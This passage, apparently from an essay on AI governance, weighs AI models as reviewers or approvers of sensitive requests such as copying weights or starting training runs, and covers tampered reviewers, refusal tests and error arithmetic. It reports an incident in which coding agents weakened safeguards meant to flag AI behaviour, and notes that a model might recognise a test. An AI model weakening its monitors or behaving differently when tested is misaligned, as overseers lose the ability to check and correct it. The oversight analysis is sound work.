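These measurements all assume that nobody has tampered with the reviewer. An AI reviewer's verdict depends on its weights, its standing instructions and the information it receives, and anyone who can change one of these can change the verdict. If the people who want to start a training run have also trained the reviewer to favour them, perhaps through a hidden loyalty, its approval is not an independent check. Adding copies of the reviewer would not help, because every copy would have the same alteration.

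The agents under review can also weaken a safeguard. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's account of an October 2026 incident in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Neither the agents under review nor the staff who direct them should be able to edit the reviewer.

A company can fix the reviewer's version and instructions, and protect them from changes as strictly as it protects the list of approvers. An outside evaluator or regulator could check the reviewer's fingerprint or run the reviewer itself. But an outsider's model may be weaker than the one whose work it checks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Thezvi notes that this model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers,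 compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

### The case for an AI approver

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it can read everything. At ten seconds each, judging the billion agent decisions at Anthropic in August would have taken about 17,000 people working full time that month. An AI also doesn't get tired or bored, so its attention wouldn't lapse when attacks are rare, as a human approver's may, but it can still miss the same kind of attack every time.

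Anthropic's retrospective test suggests that it also catches things people miss. That makes a person and a model a more promising pair than two models, though Kohli regards it as an open question whether mixed panels would be more independent.

An AI might also refuse an improper order. It has no career to protect and no family to threaten, and if its training leads it to refuse a chief executive's request for a secret copy of the weights, other copies of the same version will refuse too. But its willingness to refuse protects against leaders only if they can't train it to obey them or replace it.

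A company can measure a model's willingness to refuse the chief executive more easily than a person's. Before giving a model the job, it could send thousands of fake requests in the chief executive's name and count the refusals, then repeat the test for every new version. The results would be an imperfect guide, because the model might recognize the test.

### Whether an AI should count toward the required number

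Suppose, for illustration, that a disguised request fools a human approver 25% of the time and that an AI reviewer independently catches a third of such requests. If the AI replaces the person, 67% of disguised requests get through. If the company keeps the person and also lets the AI reject requests, the figure falls from 25% to about 17%. But if the person checks less carefully because the AI has already checked, and disguised requests now fool them 40% of the time, about 27% get through, slightly more than with no AI. The person should therefore decide before seeing the AI's verdict.

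An AI should be an extra reviewer, not one of the required approvers, for requests to copy weights, start large training runs or remove a model's limits. These requests are few enough for people to read, and the known error correlations are too high for a model's approval to replace a person's. For small experimental runs, the realistic alternative is often no review at all, so an AI could approve routine requests if people read a random sample and still review the full history before a model leaves the experiment.

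Someone also has to be able to overrule the AI, since it will refuse some valid requests. If the requester's manager has that power, the AI's refusal restrains the requester but not the manager. An independent approver should have the power instead, and should see the AI's reasons before deciding.
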